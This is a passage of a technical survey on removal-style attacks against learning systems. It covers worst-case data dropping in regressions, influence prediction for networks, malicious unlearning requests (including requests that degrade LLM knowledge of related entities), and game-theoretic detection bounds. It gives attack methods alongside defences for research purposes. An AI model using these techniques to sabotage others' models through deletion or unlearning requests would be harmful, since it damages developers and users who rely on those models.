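One dataset has 1,000 points along a line with slope −1 and a single outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The outlier pulls the fitted slope to almost +1, and deleting it would restore the slope to −1. But the fitted line passes so close to the outlier that the outlier's residual is almost zero, which makes its estimated influence tiny. The approximation therefore selects an ordinary point for deletion and does not find the reversal.

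Another dataset has 1,000 points near zero and a clump of ten points far to the right. Deleting the clump changes the slope of the fitted line from 0.52 to −0.99. Deleting any one of the ten barely changes the slope because the other nine keep the line nearly where it was, an effect statisticians call masking. Adding up the exact effects of the single deletions fails for the same reason.

A greedy search avoids both problems by deleting one sample at a time and refitting the line after each deletion. The version that calculates the exact effect of deleting each sample was the only method that passed all the tests by Huang, Burt and colleagues. However, Rubinstein and Hopkins give an artificial example in which a small change to a robust dataset makes it fragile, and neither the influence method nor a greedy search detects this.

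In all these failures, a method misses a set of samples whose removal would change the sign. An analyst can check any set a method suggests by deleting those samples and rerunning the regression, but such a set may exist even when the method finds none.

#### Certified bounds

Rubinstein and Hopkins supply the missing lower bound, with algorithms that calculate how many samples must at least be deleted to change the sign. The algorithms separately bound the sum of the individual influences and the extra effect of deleting samples together. The lower bound is valid for any dataset, regardless of how the data arose, and is close to the true minimum on well-behaved data.

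They applied the method to 14 regressions from three economics studies. One study uses satellite images of lights at night to check whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth. The other two are about cash transfers to poor households and health insurance in Oregon.

| Regression | Samples | Smallest known set that flips the sign | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures | 3,895 | 110 (2.8%) | 29 (0.7%) |
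| Cash transfers, most fragile | 4,543 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Cash transfers, most robust | 10,368 | 555 (5.4%) | 178 (1.7%) |
| Oregon insurance, most fragile | 21,881 | 72 (0.3%) | 21 (0.1%) |

The size of the known set equals the certified lower bound in only one of the 14 regressions, so the exact minimum is known only for that one. In the other 13, the known set is between 1.2 and almost four times as large as the lower bound.

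For three of the 14 regressions, removing a known set of less than 0.5% of the samples flips the sign of the result. For four others, the certified minimum rules out any such set. The remaining seven are undecided. Some conclusions fail after fewer removals, however, because a result can lose its statistical significance before its sign changes.

Categorical variables, such as region, make certification difficult. If only a few samples belong to a category, the regression cannot estimate that category's effect once they are all deleted. Rubinstein and Hopkins handle this case with a separate algorithm, which took 25 seconds on the study of growth figures, with its 209 variables. Earlier methods gave no useful certificates for real data with more than three variables.

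### Predicting the effect of deletions on neural networks

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) used influence estimates to look for the smallest set of training texts whose deletion would change the label a classifier gives a particular text. They often found relatively small sets, but these results are for simple classifiers, and influence estimates used to be much less reliable for deep networks than for regressions. They suggest using such sets to contest a decision, for example by showing that the responsible samples are mislabeled.

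*Datamodels* (2022) trains many networks on random subsets of the training data and fits a linear function that predicts a network's output from the list of samples it trained on. For deletions of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. The test included sets chosen to have the largest predicted effect, which are the ones an attacker would want to remove.

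Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate each sample's influence exactly by tracing it back through every step of a training run. When they deleted random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, their predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single such calculation gives predictions for every possible set of deletions.

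An attacker could use these tools to choose which samples to delete without thousands of training runs. But the effect of removing a random 1% of samples is easier to predict than the effect of removing a worst-case set, which combines the samples with the largest effects. The regression examples show that adding up individual effects can give badly wrong predictions for such sets. MAGIC also predicts the behaviour of a single training run with fixed random choices, which an outsider would rarely know.

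### Deletion requests

All these attacks require someone to delete samples from another person's dataset, but privacy law offers an easier way to get samples removed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a developer may also have to remove the data's influence from a trained model. Machine unlearning means updating the model as if it had never been trained on the samples.

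The surest way to remove the influence of samples from a trained model is to retrain it without them, which is called exact unlearning. Under this method, a malicious request to delete genuine samples is a removal attack. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the trained model directly. These methods give the attacker a second way to do harm, because the adjustment itself can damage the model.

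#### Requests for genuine samples

Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, measured the harm from losing data separately from the harm caused by the update method. They trained a network on about 70% of the MNIST training images and then removed 25 of those images, chosen for their poor scores under the trained model. Accuracy was 99.0% before the removal, 98.7% after full retraining, and 11.7% after an approximate update based on influence. Losing the data therefore lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and the approximate update lowered it by another 87.

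The influence update relies on the same kind of approximation as worst-case data dropping. An analyst can check the estimate in a regression by rerunning the analysis, but in unlearning the estimate becomes the new model, and its errors remain unless someone corrects them.

The choice of samples matters. When Jasiorski and colleagues removed 25 images of the digit 7 instead, accuracy after the influence update was 90.2%. But approximate methods can fail even without an attacker. Another method, based on Fisher information (a measure of how sensitive predictions are to each parameter), reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10% after a random 5% of the images were removed. Full retraining lost almost no accuracy even after a random 30% were removed.

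Their remedy, which they call healing, trains the damaged model further on the remaining data and on replacements for the removed images. Five passes brought the Fisher model back to 98.9% on MNIST. The influence model recovered to only 87.7% with replacements chosen for their similarity to the removed images, compared with 92.7% with random replacements.

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in gradient ascent, an approximate method that changes the model to increase its loss on the samples it should forget. They drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set. A normal set left an error of 3.8% on the remaining training images, but the worst left 30.9%. A more systematic search might find worse sets. With exact unlearning, the choice of images made only a slight difference, which grew a little as more images were removed.

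#### Requests for samples that were never in the data

In the main attack in *Unlearn and Burn*, the attacker submits altered images, and a developer who does not check them unlearns images on which the model never trained. The attack is outside the removal-only model because the attacker supplies new content. It is also far more destructive. With full access to the model, requests of 10 to 100 images reduced test accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Attackers who could only query the model's loss reduced it to 8.5% and 1.3%.

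Requiring requests to match the training data exactly would stop altered images, but it would also reject honest users whose copy of a photograph has passed through ordinary compression. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested six checks that tolerate small differences. These worked fairly well against large alterations. When the attacker kept the alterations small, most of the checks failed, and the malicious images were often closer to the originals than honest users' compressed copies were.

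A more effective rule is to use the submitted image only to find the most similar stored image, and to unlearn that stored image instead. The attacker's content then never reaches the model, so the attacker can only choose which genuine samples are unlearned. The developer has to keep the training data to apply this rule.

#### Contributing data and then withdrawing them

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker contributes artificial images that condense the information of many real ones, and later asks for their deletion. The request passes even an exact check because the images really were in the training data, where they helped the model. Approximate unlearning of 100 such images, 0.2% of CIFAR-10, also erased much of what the model had learned from other people's images.

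This is a borderline case, since it begins by adding samples. Full retraining would defeat it, because the developer would then have a model trained on everyone else's data.

| Request | Unlearning method | Accuracy after ordinary request | Accuracy after malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 genuine MNIST images | full retraining | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| 25 genuine MNIST images | influence update | 90.2% | 11.7% |
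| 10 genuine CIFAR-10 images | gradient ascent | 96.2% (training images) | 69.1% (training images) |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | gradient ascent | about 88% | 3.6% |
| 100 contributed CIFAR-10 images | second-order update | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| 100 contributed CIFAR-10 images | subtracting recorded training steps | 86.0% | 10.3% |

*Data Duplication* (2025) describes a related attack with a different aim. The attacker adds copies of another person's data and then demands that the developer delete the copies. Since the originals remain, the model is likely to fail a test of whether it has forgotten the data, and the attacker can accuse the developer of dishonesty.

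#### Narrower targets

Other attackers want to change one prediction instead of ruining the model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FedMUA*, studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In their example, one bank uses deletion requests to lower the credit rating of another bank's customer. They report that unlearning the most influential genuine samples was ineffective, partly because the shared model combines updates from all participants. When they altered the samples named in the requests, the attack had a success rate of 80% with 0.3% of the requests being malicious.

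*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) introduces malicious requests that distort a model's uncertainty estimates without changing its predicted labels, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the attack.

#### Language models

Unlearning requests for language models often name an entity, such as a person or brand, instead of particular training texts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that a legitimate request to erase one entity can damage what the model has learned about another. A model's internal representations of different entities overlap, even when the entities seem unrelated, so erasing one also disturbs others.

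The experiments tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. When removal requests named entities that overlapped with a target, the target's score fell by an average of 0.331, although nobody had asked to remove the target itself. The same number of random requests reduced it by 0.052. Attackers without access to the model's internals could choose the entities using another model from the same family, and a larger one sometimes worked better than direct access.

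Verifying the requests does not help, because each one is legitimate and the requested entity is in fact erased. Li, Zhu and colleagues identify which protected entities a request endangers and restore them afterwards. For general facts in the Llama model, this raised the target's score from 0.498 to 0.800, close to its original 0.842. But it also raised the score for the entities the developer was supposed to erase from 0.377 to 0.590, which reversed nearly half of the unlearning.

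## One detection problem worked through for each attack model

The experiments on altered images, deleted samples and unlearning requests used different tasks, so we cannot tell from their success rates which kind of attack is stronger. A fair comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only the attack model. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) compares addition and replacement in this way, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The same reasoning extends to removal and distortion.

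### The source identification game

A source is a random process that emits symbols from a finite list, such as a coin that gives heads or tails. A defender receives a test sequence of n symbols and must decide whether it came from a particular source X. In image forensics, X might be a camera, and the analyst must decide whether it took a given picture. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, name spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection as other problems of this form.

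The defender does not know the distribution of X, written P_X, and learns about it only from a training sequence. The attacker wants the defender to accept a sequence from another source Y as if it came from X. The game has four steps:

1. X emits the genuine training sequence.
2. The attacker inspects it and either adds fakes until they make up a share α of the final sequence, or replaces a share α of the symbols. The attacker then shuffles the result, so that a symbol's position gives no clue.
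3. The test sequence comes from X or from Y. If it comes from Y, the attacker may distort it by at most L per symbol on average.
4. The defender sees both sequences and accepts or rejects the claim that the test sequence came from X.

Rejecting a sequence from X is a false alarm, and accepting one from Y is a miss. The defender must keep the probability of a false alarm below 2^(−λn), for some chosen λ > 0, whatever X is and whatever the attacker did to the training data. Within that constraint, the defender tries to minimize misses and the attacker tries to maximize them.

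Let X be a coin that gives heads with probability 0.7 and Y a coin that gives heads with probability 0.3. The genuine training sequence has 1,000 flips, with 700 heads and 300 tails.

### The defender's worst-case test

Suppose the attacker adds 400 tails. The defender receives 700 heads and 700 tails and knows that 400 of the flips are fake, but not which ones. The genuine flips contain 70% heads if the fakes are all tails, and 30% if the fakes are all heads. Every percentage in between is also possible, so the defender cannot reject a test sequence with a share of heads in this range without risking a false alarm.

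The general test compares the test sequence with every version of the training data that could be genuine. For the comparison it uses

h(P, R) = D(P‖U) + (k/n) D(R‖U)

P is the symbol frequencies in the test sequence, R is those in the k training symbols the defender keeps, and U is those in the two sequences combined. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖U) = Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/U(a)) measures how badly U describes P. If both sequences have the same frequencies, h is zero. The probability that a single source produces both sets of frequencies is at most about 2^(−nh).

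If T stands for the frequencies in the received training data, the defender accepts when

min over Q of h(P, (T − αQ)/(1 − α)) ≤ λ − δₙ

where Q is a guess at the frequencies among the fakes and δₙ is a correction that vanishes as n grows. In other words, the defender rejects the test sequence only if no way of discarding a share α of the training data would reconcile the two. Against replacement, the defender also fills the gap with the same number of arbitrary symbols, since the attacker removed that many genuine ones.

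Barni and Tondi proved that for long sequences no permitted test does better than the worst-case test, whatever the attacker does. Suppose a rival test rejects a pair of sequences that the worst-case test accepts. Then h is small for some guess Q, so some source could have emitted the test sequence and the remaining training data with probability above 2^(−λn), and an attacker could have added exactly the fakes in Q. Against that source and that attacker, the rival test would raise too many false alarms. Every permitted test must therefore accept everything that the worst-case test accepts, so it misses at least as many sequences from Y.

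Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. A rational defender will choose it and a rational attacker will expect this, so each has only one reasonable choice. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. As Barni and Tondi point out, players are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, especially if there are several. The test also does not depend on Y, so the defender needs no information about the source that the attacker will use.

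The attacker's best strategy is harder to find because the attacker has to corrupt the training data before seeing the test sequence. Barni and Tondi first solved an easier version in which the attacker sees the sequence from Y in advance. They then argued that, for long sequences, seeing it in advance doesn't change which sources the attacker can disguise, because the attacker knows P_Y and the frequencies in a long sequence from Y are almost certainly close to it. For addition they only sketched the proof, and for replacement they said that the same approach works. Advance knowledge matters much more in the setting of Gao and colleagues, because a single test input is far less predictable than the frequencies in a long sequence.

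### The blinding corruption level

The blinding corruption level is the smallest share α at which the defender can no longer tell X from Y reliably, even if the attacker doesn't change the test sequence. "Reliably" means the probabilities of both errors fall exponentially as n grows. To find this level, Barni and Tondi let n go to infinity and λ to zero. In that limit, the defender accepts only if some possible version of the genuine training data matches the test sequence exactly.

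The level depends on the L1 distance d = Σ |P_X(a) − P_Y(a)|, which is twice the total variation distance. For the two coins, heads and tails each contribute 0.4, so d = 0.8.

#### Addition

1. The attacker adds fakes with frequencies Q, so the defender receives T = (1 − α)P_X + αQ.
2. The defender discards symbols with frequencies Q′, which leaves P_X + (α/(1 − α))(Q − Q′).
3. The attack succeeds if this can equal P_Y for some choice of Q and Q′.
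4. Over the symbols that are more common under Y than under X, the differences in probability add up to d/2. Q − Q′ can contribute at most 1 over these symbols, so the attack needs α/(1 − α) ≥ d/2.

Solving for α gives a blinding level of d/(2 + d). For the two coins this is 0.8/2.8 = 0.286, or 400 fakes among 1,400 flips. If the attacker adds only 300 tails, the defender receives 700 heads and 600 tails. Discarding 300 heads leaves 40% heads, which is still above the 30% expected from Y, so the defender can tell that the original flips did not come from Y.

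The level stays the same if X and Y swap roles, which Barni and Tondi acknowledge might seem counterintuitive when the attacker can only add samples. Suppose X gives 60% heads and Y gives only heads, so that d is again 0.8. The attacker cannot remove the 400 genuine tails from the training data, however many heads it adds. But after it has added 400 heads, the defender must consider the possibility that all 400 tails are fake. Discarding them leaves only heads, which matches Y.

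#### Replacement

An attacker who replaces a share α of the training data can move its frequencies by up to 2α in L1 distance, because each replacement lowers one frequency and raises another. The defender must allow for a change of the same size in any direction. The attack therefore succeeds if d ≤ 4α, so the blinding level is d/4. The attacker does best by moving the training data halfway from X to Y.

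For the two coins this gives 0.8/4 = 0.2. The attacker turns 200 heads into tails, and the defender receives 500 heads and 500 tails. Any 200 of these flips may be replacements, so the genuine share of heads could be anything from 30% to 70%.

Barni and Tondi's paper prints 0.1 for this example, which contradicts its own formulas. For coins with heads probabilities p and q, d is 2|p − q|, so d/4 is |p − q|/2, or 0.2. The paper instead divides |p − q| by four. It also says the defender can still tolerate a distortion of the test sequence of |p − q| − 2α, which is 0.2 at α = 0.1 and reaches zero only at α = 0.2. Counting flips gives the same result. After 100 replacements the defender receives 600 heads and 400 tails. Undoing any 100 replacements cannot bring the share of heads below 50%, so the defender still rejects a sequence with 30%.

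If X and Y have no symbol in common, d is 2 and both levels are one half. For sources that are more alike, replacement needs a smaller share than addition. Barni and Tondi describe the two attacks as very similar when α is small, but this is true only in absolute terms. With α = 0.01, replacement can hide a distance of 0.040, twice the 0.020 that addition can hide. The absolute difference is largest at α of about 0.29, where the distances are 1.17 for replacement and 0.83 for addition.

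### The security margin

An attacker who cannot corrupt enough training data may still succeed by also distorting the test sequence. The security margin is the largest average distortion L at which the defender can tell the sources apart.

With clean training data, the margin is the earth mover's distance between P_X and P_Y. If each changed flip counts as a distortion of 1, this distance is 0.4 for the two coins. If 1,000 test flips from Y include 300 heads, the attacker turns 400 tails into heads to reach the 700 expected from X. Barni and Tondi stress in their earlier work on distortion-limited attacks that random noise of the same size would not have this effect. If each flip from Y changes with probability 0.4, the share of heads becomes 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is still easy to distinguish from 0.7.

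They also proved that the margin is the same whether the defender knows P_X exactly or learns it from clean training data. Learning it only makes the errors fall more slowly as the sequences grow.

Corrupting the training data shrinks the margin, because the attacker can move the training data towards Y and the test sequence towards X. For the two coins, the margin is 0.4 − α/(1 − α) with addition and 0.4 − 2α with replacement, until it reaches zero at the blinding level.

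Even below the blinding level, corruption makes misses more likely. With λ close to zero, the probability of a miss falls roughly as 2^(−εn), where Barni and Tondi give the exponent for addition as

ε = min over R and P of [(1 − α)c D(R‖P_X) + D(P‖P_Y)]

Here c is the length of the received training sequence divided by n. The minimum is taken over all pairs of frequencies R and P that are close enough for the attack to make them match, where R describes the genuine training data and P the sequence from Y. A miss happens when the two sequences are this close by chance. For replacement, the factor (1 − α) disappears because the genuine training sequence has the full length.

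The table applies these formulas to the two coins. The exponents apply when both received sequences have the same length and the attacker does not distort the test sequence.

| Share corrupted | Margin, addition | Margin, replacement | Exponent ε, addition | Exponent ε, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 |
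| 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defender needs about 80 flips with clean training data to reduce the probability of a miss to one in a million. The number rises to about 160 with 10% fakes added, 300 with 10% of the flips replaced, and 600 with 20% fakes added. These figures ignore factors that change more slowly with n, so they are useful only for comparison.

Sources with many possible values need more work, because there are many ways to turn one distribution into another. If the cost of changing a value i to a value j is |i − j| or its square, there is a simple way to find the cheapest one. One starts with the smallest values of both distributions, matches as much probability as possible, and continues upwards. For two normal distributions and squared cost, Barni and Tondi give the margin as

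(μ_X − μ_Y)² + (σ_X − σ_Y)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If two cameras produce brightness values with means of 100 and 103 and standard deviations of 10 and 14, the margin is 9 + 16 = 25, equivalent to a typical change of five brightness levels per pixel.

### The same argument for removal and distortion

In the conclusions of their 2017 paper, Barni and Tondi name two further attacks on the training data for study, but they do not solve either. In one, the attacker removes samples without adding any. In the other, the attacker modifies the training sequence up to a certain distortion. The calculations below use Barni and Tondi's argument, in which the defender considers every training set the attacker could have started from, but the calculations themselves are not theirs.

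#### Removal

Let β be the share of the genuine training data that the attacker removes.

1. The attacker removes symbols with frequencies Q, so the defender receives T = (P_X − βQ)/(1 − β).
2. The defender considers every way of putting the missing symbols back. If they had frequencies Q′, the genuine data had frequencies (1 − β)T + βQ′, which equals P_X + β(Q′ − Q).
3. For this to equal P_Y, Q′ − Q must again make up a total difference of d/2, so the attack needs β ≥ d/2.

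The level for the two coins is 0.4. The attacker deletes 400 heads, which leaves 300 heads and 300 tails. The defender can't tell whether the 400 missing flips were heads, which would mean the original data contained 70% heads, or tails, which would mean it contained 30%.

When X and Y have no symbol in common, d/2 is 1. The attacker would have to delete the entire training sequence, because any genuine symbol that remains rules out Y.

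#### Distortion

Let D be the maximum average distortion that the attacker may cause in the training data. The attacker can turn P_X into any distribution T within earth mover's distance D, so the defender must consider every distribution within distance D of T. If P_Y is one of these, then P_X and P_Y are at most 2D apart by the triangle inequality.

Conversely, the attack succeeds whenever the earth mover's distance between P_X and P_Y is at most 2D, because the attacker can aim for an equal mixture of the two. Creating this mixture takes half the movement needed to turn P_X into P_Y, so it lies within D of both. If the attacker can also distort the test sequence, the same argument gives a security margin equal to the earth mover's distance minus 2D.

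For the two coins the earth mover's distance is 0.4, so D = 0.2. Since every change to a coin flip has the same cost, this is the same attack as replacement. The two attacks differ for sources that emit temperature readings in whole degrees, as these two pairs show:

| Level at which the attack succeeds | X always 20°, Y always 21° | X 99% 20° and 1% 120°, Y always 20° |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (share of final data) | 50% | 0.99% |
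| Removal (share of genuine data) | 100% | 1% |
| Replacement (share of genuine data) | 50% | 0.5% |
| Average distortion | 0.5° | 0.5° |

An attacker limited by average distortion finds both pairs equally hard. The attacker changes half the readings by one degree in the left pair and 5 readings in 1,000 by 100 degrees in the right pair, so the average change is half a degree in both. For an attacker who can replace readings freely, the left pair is a hundred times harder because it requires changing a hundred times as many readings.

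### Counting samples instead of shares

The blinding levels for the two coins, 0.40 for removal and 0.286 for addition, are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals. Both attacks require corrupting the same number of samples.

| Attack | Level | For the two coins | Per 1,000 genuine flips | Heads and tails received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | d/(2 + d) of the final data | 0.286 | add 400 tails | 700 and 700 |
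| Removal | d/2 of the genuine data | 0.40 | remove 400 heads | 300 and 300 |
| Replacement | d/4 of the genuine data | 0.20 | replace 200 heads with tails | 500 and 500 |
| Average distortion | half the earth mover's distance | 0.20 | turn 200 heads into tails | 500 and 500 |

An attacker who replaces samples needs half as many as one who adds or removes them, because each replacement removes a head and adds a tail. Turning training data typical of X (700 heads and 300 tails) into data typical of Y (300 heads and 700 tails) takes 400 removals and 400 additions, or 800 steps. The attacker has to make only half of these steps, because the defender must allow for as many steps as the attacker can take. With addition, the attacker adds 400 tails, and the defender must allow for the possibility that 400 of the heads were added. With removal, the attacker deletes 400 heads, and the defender must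 allow for 400 missing tails. With replacement, the attacker makes the 400 steps by replacing 200 heads with tails.

The defender's caution makes the attacker's task much easier. If the defender simply trusted the training data, the attacker would have to reduce the share of heads in the data itself to 30%, which would take about 1,333 added tails, 571 removed heads or 400 replacements. But such a defender could not keep false alarms rare. After the attacker had added only 400 tails, the data would be 50% heads, and the defender would reject nearly every long sequence that really came from X.

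A defender may also be able to abstain. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) studies a detector that can do so when the samples are contaminated but must decide when they are clean.

### Assumptions behind the levels

Barni and Tondi assume that the sources are memoryless, meaning that each symbol is independent of those before it. The order of the symbols then carries no information, so *Detection Games with a Fully Active Attacker* calls it quite reasonable for the defender to use only symbol frequencies. This can be a serious weakness for sources with memory. A source that strictly alternates between heads and tails has the same frequencies as a fair coin, so d is zero and the test cannot separate them, although a defender who looked at the order could easily do so. Neighbouring pixels in pictures are also usually similar, so a defender who counts only brightness values ignores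 much of the evidence.

The alphabet must also be finite. Barni and Tondi suggest continuous sources and certain sources with memory as extensions.

The results describe what happens as the sequences become very long. When the test and training sequences each have 1,000 flips, the correction δₙ is about 0.04, which is large compared with the differences the test has to detect. For example, h is 0.061 for a test sequence with 70% heads and training data with 50%. With a million flips in each, δₙ falls to about 0.0001.

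The defender must also know how many flips the attacker can replace. Suppose the defender allows for 100 replacements in 1,000 flips, but the attacker makes 200. The defender receives a training sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails, and so accepts sequences with 40% to 60% heads. Sequences from X typically have 70% heads, so the defender raises false alarms on nearly all of them. The defender still rejects sequences from Y, which get through only if the attacker's replacements and those the defender allows for add up to at least 400. A defender who allows for 300 as a precaution would therefore let sequences from Y through after only 100 replacements.

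The attack at the blinding level works because the same training data could have come from either source, and the defender knows nothing else about X. With a few dozen flips that certainly came from X, the defender could tell whether X gives 70% or 30% heads, however badly the attacker had corrupted the rest of the data.

In this game the attacker distorts only test sequences from Y, but some attackers also want to cause false alarms. Barni and Tondi's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Binary Detection* (2021) gives the example of someone who manipulates a picture so that it seems to come from an innocent person's camera. It also mentions later work in which the attacker is penalized for each distortion instead of facing a fixed limit.

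Barni and Tondi acknowledge that the theory is difficult to apply to machine-learning systems, because it requires precise statistical models of data that is hard to describe statistically. For a collection of photographs, for example, nobody can look up P_X and P_Y and calculate d. They still expect the theory to give useful insight into how secure a detector can be in practice.

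## How much stronger one attack model is than another

In the two-coin game, an attacker who replaces flips needs half as many as one who adds or removes them to reach the point where no amount of data helps the defender. Below that point, attack models can also be compared by how many samples the defender needs to succeed. This ranking depends heavily on the task. Removal is the weakest attack by a small margin when the defender only has to choose between two known distributions, but it can make learning an unknown distribution impossible where addition cannot.

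### Budgets as sets of distributions

An oblivious attacker turns the true distribution p into another distribution p′. The budget η determines which p′ the attacker may choose:

Huber: p′(x) ≥ (1 − η) p(x) for every x

Subtractive: p′(x) ≤ (1 + η) p(x) for every x

Total variation: ½ Σ |p′(x) − p(x)| ≤ η

An attacker who adds samples can introduce new values and make existing ones rarer, but cannot eliminate any. Removing samples can eliminate a rare value but cannot introduce a new one. Total variation contamination, the oblivious form of replacement, can both introduce and eliminate values, so for the same η, the set of distributions it can produce contains the sets for adding and removing.

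Papers scale the removal budget in two ways. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes removal as conditioning on an event of probability 1 − η, which caps p′(x) at p(x)/(1 − η). Vallinayagam and colleagues use a probability of at least 1/(1 + η), which gives the cap of (1 + η)p(x) above. With a budget of 10%, an attacker can remove 10% of the data under the first convention and 9.1% under the second. This difference is of order η², and Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that a change this small in the budget alters the sample size needed for testing by at most a constant factor.

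### Telling two known distributions apart

Suppose the defender knows two distributions, p and q, and receives corrupted samples from one of them. Vallinayagam and colleagues ask how many samples the defender needs before the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most 1/10.

For each attack model there is a pair of distributions p\* and q\*, one from the set around p and one from the set around q, that are hardest to tell apart. Statisticians call them least favourable distributions. The best test between p\* and q\* is also the best test against the attacker, so the problem reduces to ordinary testing without an attack. The required sample size is then a constant multiple of 1/H², where

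H² = Σ (√p\*(x) − √q\*(x))²

Huber worked out these pairs for addition and total variation in 1965. Vallinayagam and colleagues did the same for removal in 2026, which they say nobody had done before.

Their main example has three symbols, one of them very rare:

| Symbol | Probability under p | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4990 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5008 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.0002 | 0 |

The symbols a and b each have almost the same probability under both distributions, so they carry little information. A single c in clean data proves that the data came from p, and c appears about once in every 5,000 samples from p. The next table gives 1/H² for several budgets, calculated from the formulas of Vallinayagam and colleagues.

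| Budget η | Addition | Removal | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.009% | 45,000 | 9,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.010% | 56,000 | 9,900 | 1,600,000 |
| 0.018% | 850,000 | 48,000 | 2,400,000 |
| 0.020% | 1,600,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,800,000 |

Under total variation contamination, an attacker needs a budget of only 0.010% to make c useless for telling p from q. The attacker turns half of the c's in data from p into other symbols and plants equally many in data from q, so that c has probability 0.0001 either way. The defender then has to rely on a and b, which takes over a million samples. An attacker who can only add samples, or only remove them, needs twice the budget, 0.020%. With only additions, the c's in data from p stay, so the attacker must plant c's in data from q at the full rate of 0.0002. With only removals, the attacker can't plant any c's in data from q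 and must delete all of them from data from p.

Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Let n(η) be the required sample size, and let ≲ mean "at most a constant times". For all p and q, and for small budgets up to a quarter of the total variation distance between them,

n_add(η) ≲ n_TV(η) ≲ n_add(2η)

n_rem(η) ≲ n_TV(η) ≲ n_rem((2 + s)η)

n_rem(η) ≲ n_add(η) ≲ n_rem((1 + s)η)

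where s can be any fixed positive number, however small, and the constants do not depend on p or q.

The factor of two cannot be lowered, and the extra s is also necessary. In the example, the defender needs 600,000 samples under total variation contamination with a budget of 0.009%. With twice that budget, an attacker who adds samples does at least as well, since the defender then needs 850,000. An attacker who removes samples with the doubled budget leaves a tenth of the c's in place, and the defender needs only 48,000. This gap grows without limit as c becomes rarer.

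The theorems are harder to prove than they look because an attacker who removes samples usually cannot imitate one who adds them, whatever the budget. A removal budget of slightly more than 1% can also eliminate a value that makes up 1% of the data, which adding samples can never do. Vallinayagam and colleagues instead compare how close each attacker can bring p\* and q\* to each other.

### The clipped likelihood ratio test

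With clean data, the best test adds up log(p(x)/q(x)) over the samples and chooses p if the total is positive. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is infinite for the symbol c, so an attacker who plants a single c in data from q makes this test choose p. To prevent this, Huber clipped the ratio, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. The clipped ratio equals p\*(x)/q\*(x), so the least favourable distributions determine the right limits.

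For total variation contamination with a budget of 0.009%, the upper limit is 1.22. A c then adds 0.20 to the total, about 125 times as much as a b, so it is still strong evidence but no longer decisive.

There is no upper limit against removal with a budget of 0.018%. The attacker cannot add a c, so any c that survives still proves that the data came from p. The figure in the table is 48,000 because about one sample in 50,000 is a surviving c.

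The limits depend on η, and Vallinayagam and colleagues show that underestimating it slightly can make the test choose the wrong distribution. Suppose the defender sets the limits for a removal budget of 0.018%, but the attacker can remove slightly more than 0.020% and deletes every c from data that came from p. In the defender's test, each a subtracts 0.00164 from the total and each b adds 0.00160. These weights allow for an occasional c under p, so data with no c count slightly against p. Each sample lowers the total by about 0.00002 on average. After 100,000 samples the total is around −1.9, with chance variation of about 0.5. The test then wrongly chooses q more than 99.9% of the time, and collecting more data makes this error even more likely.

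Overestimating the budget is safe but can require much more data. A defender who prepares for a budget of 0.020% needs about 1.5 million samples, about 30 times as many as one who knows that the attacker can remove at most 0.018%. In general, the required sample size can rise from not much more than 1/η to 1/η² when the budget grows by a vanishing fraction of itself. So no general method can turn a test that tolerates a budget of η into one that tolerates 1.01η with only a constant factor more data.

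These jumps have limits. If η is at most D/4, where D is the total variation distance between p and q, the required sample size always lies between 1/D and 1/D², up to constants. Budgets below about H²/9, with H² calculated for the clean distributions, have almost no effect. In the example, this threshold is one sample in 45,000.

### Where removal does more harm than addition

The order changes when the defender must estimate an unknown distribution instead of choosing between two. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) call a class of distributions learnable if a finite sample is enough to estimate any member to any desired accuracy in total variation distance. When the sample is attacked, they require only that the error be at most a fixed multiple of η, plus an amount that shrinks with more data.

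Every learnable class remains learnable under Huber contamination. The proof uses an algorithm that goes through every subset of a suitable size from the received data, at least one of which contains no fake samples. It runs the original learner on each subset and picks the best estimate with a standard selection method. The algorithm is too slow to use in practice, since 100 samples already have 17 trillion subsets of size ten, but the theorem concerns only how much data is needed.

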